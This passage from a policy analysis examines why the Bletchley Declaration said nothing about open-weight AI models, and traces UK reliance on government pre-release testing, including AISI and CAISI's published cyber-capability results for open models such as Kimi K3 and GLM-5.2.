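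Commercial interests help explain these positions. Axios noted that chip makers such as Nvidia benefit from every additional model, whoever develops it, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they can run. OpenAI's signature suggests that a company's business model does not fully predict its position. A company may also have expected a letter about American leadership to help it with a government worried about Chinese open models.

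The UK government had also moved towards supporting open-source AI. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued in a June 2026 speech that the main question was who gets to shape AI. The government's *New backing for open source AI builders* reported that DSIT had just held an event with Nvidia for hundreds of open-source developers. OpenUK quotes the AI minister as saying before the New Delhi summit that "the UK will become the home of open source AI". These shifts count against any explanation of the Declaration's silence that assumes permanent camps for and against open weights, though they are not evidence of what ministers or companies wanted in 2023.

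### Ranking the explanations

The explanations are compatible, and several probably contributed. The table ranks them by how much of the Declaration's silence on open weights each seems to explain.

| Explanation | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| The text was a general statement of principles | It settled no release practice of any kind, and Clifford said that officials had to keep it high-level | That this alone would have kept out a rule on open release |
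| Governments disagreed and needed consensus | Open source was contested, and Clifford said that it came up in the communiqué | That disagreement removed or prevented a sentence about it |
| The agenda was about frontier risk | The UK chose the agenda, and later summits with broader themes mentioned open models | That a broader agenda at Bletchley would have had the same effect |
| The US had postponed its decision | The order asked for a study two days before the summit | That US negotiators avoided the subject for this reason |
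| The EU was still negotiating its Act | The talks were unfinished, and member states disagreed about foundation models | That this affected the Declaration |
| Companies lobbied | Companies on both sides tried to influence the wider debate | That any of them influenced this part of the text |

The best explanation is that the Declaration was written in general terms. The evidence for this is direct, and such a general text would have excluded a rule on open models even if everyone had agreed about them. Disagreement is a close second, though the two are hard to separate because Clifford presented the general wording as part of finding common ground. Disagreement better explains why governments still set no limit on open release after 2023, when they wrote more detailed texts.

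Drafts of the Declaration could change this ranking of explanations. If an early version had a sentence on open models that a later one lacked, disagreement would become the leading explanation, and the governments' comments might show whether the American study or a company's request contributed. If no draft mentioned the subject, the UK's choice of agenda would look more important than the negotiations.

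## Government testing in place of a rule on open weights

On the second day at Bletchley, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test advanced models before and after release. They set no conditions for open release and gave nobody the power to block it. Testing has nevertheless been the UK's main response to open weights since then.

### The statement of 2 November

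The UK government issued the statement as chair of the session. The statement lists ten countries (Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US) and the EU. The industry participants were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

The agreement therefore included two developers of open-weight models, Meta and Mistral. China did not join, although it had agreed the Declaration the day before. Meta led the field in open models at the time, so China's absence may have seemed minor. By July 2026, the open models that AISI considered most likely to lead in cyber skills came from Chinese companies, and China had still not joined.

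Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding, and the wording supports this. Governments "plan" to invest in testing, "depending on their circumstances", and to share results where they can do so safely. Developers remained responsible for designing and conducting safety tests, while governments recognised an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations took place.

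Sunak said that companies should not be left to "mark their own homework". The UK government press release described a move away from companies having sole responsibility for determining whether their models were safe, which overstated what was agreed. Governments could now test models, but only if companies chose to hand them over. The participants set no pass mark and did not say what would follow from a bad result.

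There is no mention of open release in the statement, but publishing weights is a form of deployment, so the statement covers it. Governments planned to share test results with other countries "where the frontier AI model will be deployed". An openly released model is deployed wherever someone downloads it, so on a literal reading the results should go to every country, including those outside the group. The participants were probably thinking of commercial services that launch in one country at a time.

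### Why the test before release matters more

Testing a model behind an API after launch is nearly as useful as testing it before, because the developer can still correct the model or withdraw it. After an open release, the developer cannot correct or withdraw the copies people have already downloaded, and can only warn people about a bad result.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model has an unnoticed ability that causes harm at a steady rate of *h* a month and would remain useful to criminals for *L* months. Testers discover it after *d* months. If the developer of an API then blocks it completely, the total harm is *hd*. If the weights are public, the harm continues, apart from the share *w* that defenders can prevent once they know about it:

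*hd* + (1 − *w*)*h*(*L* − *d*).

If *L* is 24 months, *d* is two months and *w* is a half (all invented figures), the harm is 2*h* for the API and 13*h* for the open model. A test before release that led the developer to hold the model back would have prevented all of the harm in either case, so it would have prevented more than six times as much with the open model.

The calculation favours APIs because it assumes that developers can block a misuse completely, which they seldom do. It also shows that testing an open model late can still be worthwhile. A warning that a model can exploit known software flaws may lead people to repair them, so *w* could be high. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, defenders may not be able to do much quickly.

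### Two answers in February 2024

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on large language models on 2 February 2024. The committee found "a credible security risk" in the uncontrolled spread of highly capable open models, but it thought that banning them entirely "would be disproportionate and likely ineffective". The Royal Academy of Engineering had told the committee that many models would be hosted overseas, and the committee noted that no central registry existed for tracing a released model to its source.

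The committee asked AISI to find ways to identify and track models after release, and to set common expectations for their documentation. It also asked AISI to review how safe it was to publish the code, weights and training data of some types of model. With this last request, the committee came close to asking for a policy on open release, but AISI had no power to impose one.

The committee's position on testing went well beyond the Bletchley statement. It called it "naïve" to believe that voluntary agreements would suffice in the long term. The recent upheaval at OpenAI had shown that the people a government makes agreements with can change suddenly, and the minister had acknowledged that there were no testing agreements with Chinese firms. The committee therefore recommended mandatory tests for "high-risk high-impact" models. It also called for clearly defined powers to enforce safety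 recommendations, suspend a release, recall a model from the market and order websites to take it down.

Suspension would be the most useful of these powers for open models, because it applies while the developer still holds the only copies. A take-down notice would not remove the copies people already had. The committee also insisted that the criteria for testing should not create undue barriers to the market, "particularly to open access providers". A small developer would presumably find a long evaluation harder to afford than OpenAI would.

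Four days later, the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), its response to a consultation on how to regulate AI. Ministers presented it to Parliament as a Command Paper, so it states government policy, unlike the October 2023 papers.

The government wrote that open release had "overall, been beneficial for innovation, transparency, and accountability", and that it was committed to defending the value of openness. It also noted "an emerging consensus on the need to explore" testing the most powerful systems before deployment, including those that developers might release openly, but this was a weak commitment. The government was firmer in a later paragraph, writing that "all powerful and potentially dangerous systems should be thoroughly risk-assessed before being released". This applies to open and closed models alike, but the government did not say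 who should assess them or whether a bad result should prevent release.

Respondents to the consultation gave ministers little direction. Some worried about wider access to AI through open source, leaks or malicious use, while a similar number stressed how much open source contributed to innovation and trust.

In a list of questions for future policy, the government asked whether certain capabilities should "trigger controls on open release", what the negative consequences would be, how to set the thresholds and what controls it could impose. DSIT's guidance to companies had left much the same questions open three months earlier. This time the government promised to discuss open release with experts in the summer of 2024 and to publish an update on developers' responsibilities by the end of the year.

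The Conservatives lost office in July 2024, before that timetable ended. Sunak had already sounded less interested in new rules. In May, Computing quoted him as writing that the government opposed a blanket ban on AI, was "not legislating" and was "pro-open source".

The Lords committee continued to press the government, though not mainly about security. The government had replied to the committee's report by 2 May, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, and the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, wrote back asking for more action on copyright and competition. In November 2024 she told the Lords that the new government "must avoid policies that limit open source AI development", according to Computer Weekly's *Conservative peer urges government not to limit open source AI*. Her committee had tried to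 reconcile this aim with mandatory testing by protecting "low-risk" open models, but any test that can suspend a release will limit open development whenever a model fails it.

### What AISI has tested

In the same response, the UK government said that AISI would consider open source systems as well as those with controlled access. It also said that AISI "is not a regulator" and would not designate any system as safe, because the available evaluation techniques might not justify such a verdict. If AISI found a dangerous capability, it would discuss mitigations with the developer and work with the rest of government. This procedure is of little help once a model's weights are public, because the developer no longer controls the model.

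AISI's published work on named open-weight models is recent and mostly about cyber skills:

| Model | Release of weights | UK results published | Before or after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several unnamed models | January to September 2025 | July 2026, as a lag only | Not stated |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | July 2026 | After |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | July 2026 | After |
| Kimi K3 | Planned by 27 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, jointly with CAISI | Before the planned date |

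The US body took a similar approach to GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) completed its assessment on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, by which time anyone could have obtained a copy.

Kimi K3 best fits what governments agreed at Bletchley. Moonshot launched it as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint test results four days before that deadline, when Moonshot could in principle still have changed its plans. The two institutes made no recommendation about release, and neither had any evident power to enforce one on a company in China.

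The early testing was also limited. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, the institutes ran only a selective set of cyber tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability came from a single benchmark. AISI had planned to run its usual tests once the weights were out, so the fuller results would come too late to inform the decision to release them. A developer could avoid this by giving evaluators secure access to the finished weights before publishing them, as DSIT had suggested in 2023, but the developer would have to agree.

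### What the tests can tell a government

Capability tests work well for comparing what models can do, as the Kimi K3 assessment shows. One part tested how far a model could turn each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, whereas the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

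The other part was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

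Officials can use findings like these to warn the owners of such networks, check a developer's claims, and see how quickly open models are catching up with closed ones.

The tests are also useful on price. AISI estimated that one long attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, and V4-Pro got less far for the money. Still, a low price lets an attacker keep trying. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give about a 90% chance of at least one success:

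1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

However, one success in ten runs is weak evidence for a 10% success rate, since it is consistent with rates from well under 1% to about 45%. Repeated failures would also be riskier for the attacker in a real network, because the simulated one had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### What the tests leave out

The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on the US closed models to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The figures of 17 steps for Kimi K3 and 28.5 for the stronger model therefore compare ability, and a criminal might get further with the weaker model if the stronger one refuses to help.

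A test also measures the model only as it was at the time, before other people have fine-tuned it or built software around it. AISI could not tell whether models stalled in the network attack because they lacked hacking skill or because they could not keep a long plan going. The difference matters for an open release because someone might overcome a planning problem by connecting the same weights to better tools or to a second model that did the planning, whereas they would have to train the model if it lacked hacking skill.

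These tests also covered only cyber capabilities, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about anything else. An open model that did badly at hacking could still help someone working on a biological weapon.

The largest omission from the tests is the benefits of open release. AISI listed several in its July 2026 results, including safety research by its own Model Transparency team that needs access to weights, but it gave scores only for the ability to attack computers. In the tasks that both models completed every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. That saving is available to a small firm checking its own software as much as to a thief. A government that decided on release from capability tests alone would know almost nothing about the benefits it was giving up.

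### The position in 2026

No general UK law requires developers to test a model before publishing its weights, or restricts publication because of what the model can do. The Labour government elected in July 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not introduced a frontier AI bill by September 2026. The government can therefore test an open model only if the developer cooperates or once the weights are public.

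The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making or supplying AI models designed to generate sexual images of children. This would cover someone who published the weights of such a model. The offence depends on what the model is designed to do, so it would not cover publishing a general-purpose model that someone else later misused.

Bletchley also led to an international review of the evidence. The UK government's *"State of the Science" Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) announced that the countries present would support an independent report on frontier AI, and that the UK had commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead it. This became the International AI Safety Report. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and his colleagues recognised that open weights help researchers and people with fewer resources. Their warnings about recall,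 safeguards and monitoring resembled DSIT's in 2023. The report assesses evidence for governments and does not recommend a rule on release.

### Caution or delay

In 2024, the UK government made the best case for testing first. It said its first challenge was "one of knowledge", because nobody fully understood what the most powerful systems could do. It also said that binding rules introduced too soon might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly or stifle innovation. Kapoor and colleagues wanted evidence of marginal risk before anyone restricted open models, for similar reasons.

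Events so far have supported this argument fairly well. The government's early idea was to choose which models to regulate by combining the computing power used in training with scores on capability tests. A fixed limit on computing power alone would have become outdated as training became more efficient. The open models that AISI tested were also still behind the best closed ones, so the most dangerous model in the world has not yet been published while the government waited.

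The House of Lords committee argued against relying on voluntary testing, warning that it would leave the government unable to respond if dangerous capabilities emerged suddenly, and that powerful models would not come only from friendly countries. The government had conceded part of this when it wrote that voluntary arrangements would be "much harder" to govern if more firms built highly capable systems. More firms now build such systems, and several of the most important for open release are in China.

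A UK statute would not have bound Moonshot or Z.ai either, which is a real weakness in the committee's case. It could have covered UK developers and British sites that host models. That would have had some value, but it would not have kept foreign models out of the country. The committee itself thought a complete ban would probably fail.

Testing was a sensible choice in November 2023, when officials knew little about the models and had only just set up an institute to examine them. Three years later, testing alone is harder to defend as a policy. AISI can now report that an open model reaches step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack, but ministers have never said whether completing 17 steps, or all 32, would be a reason to keep a model's weights private. They also have not published an answer to their own 2024 question about which capabilities should trigger controls. More tests will not settle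 that question, because the answer depends on how much risk the government will accept in return for the benefits of openness.
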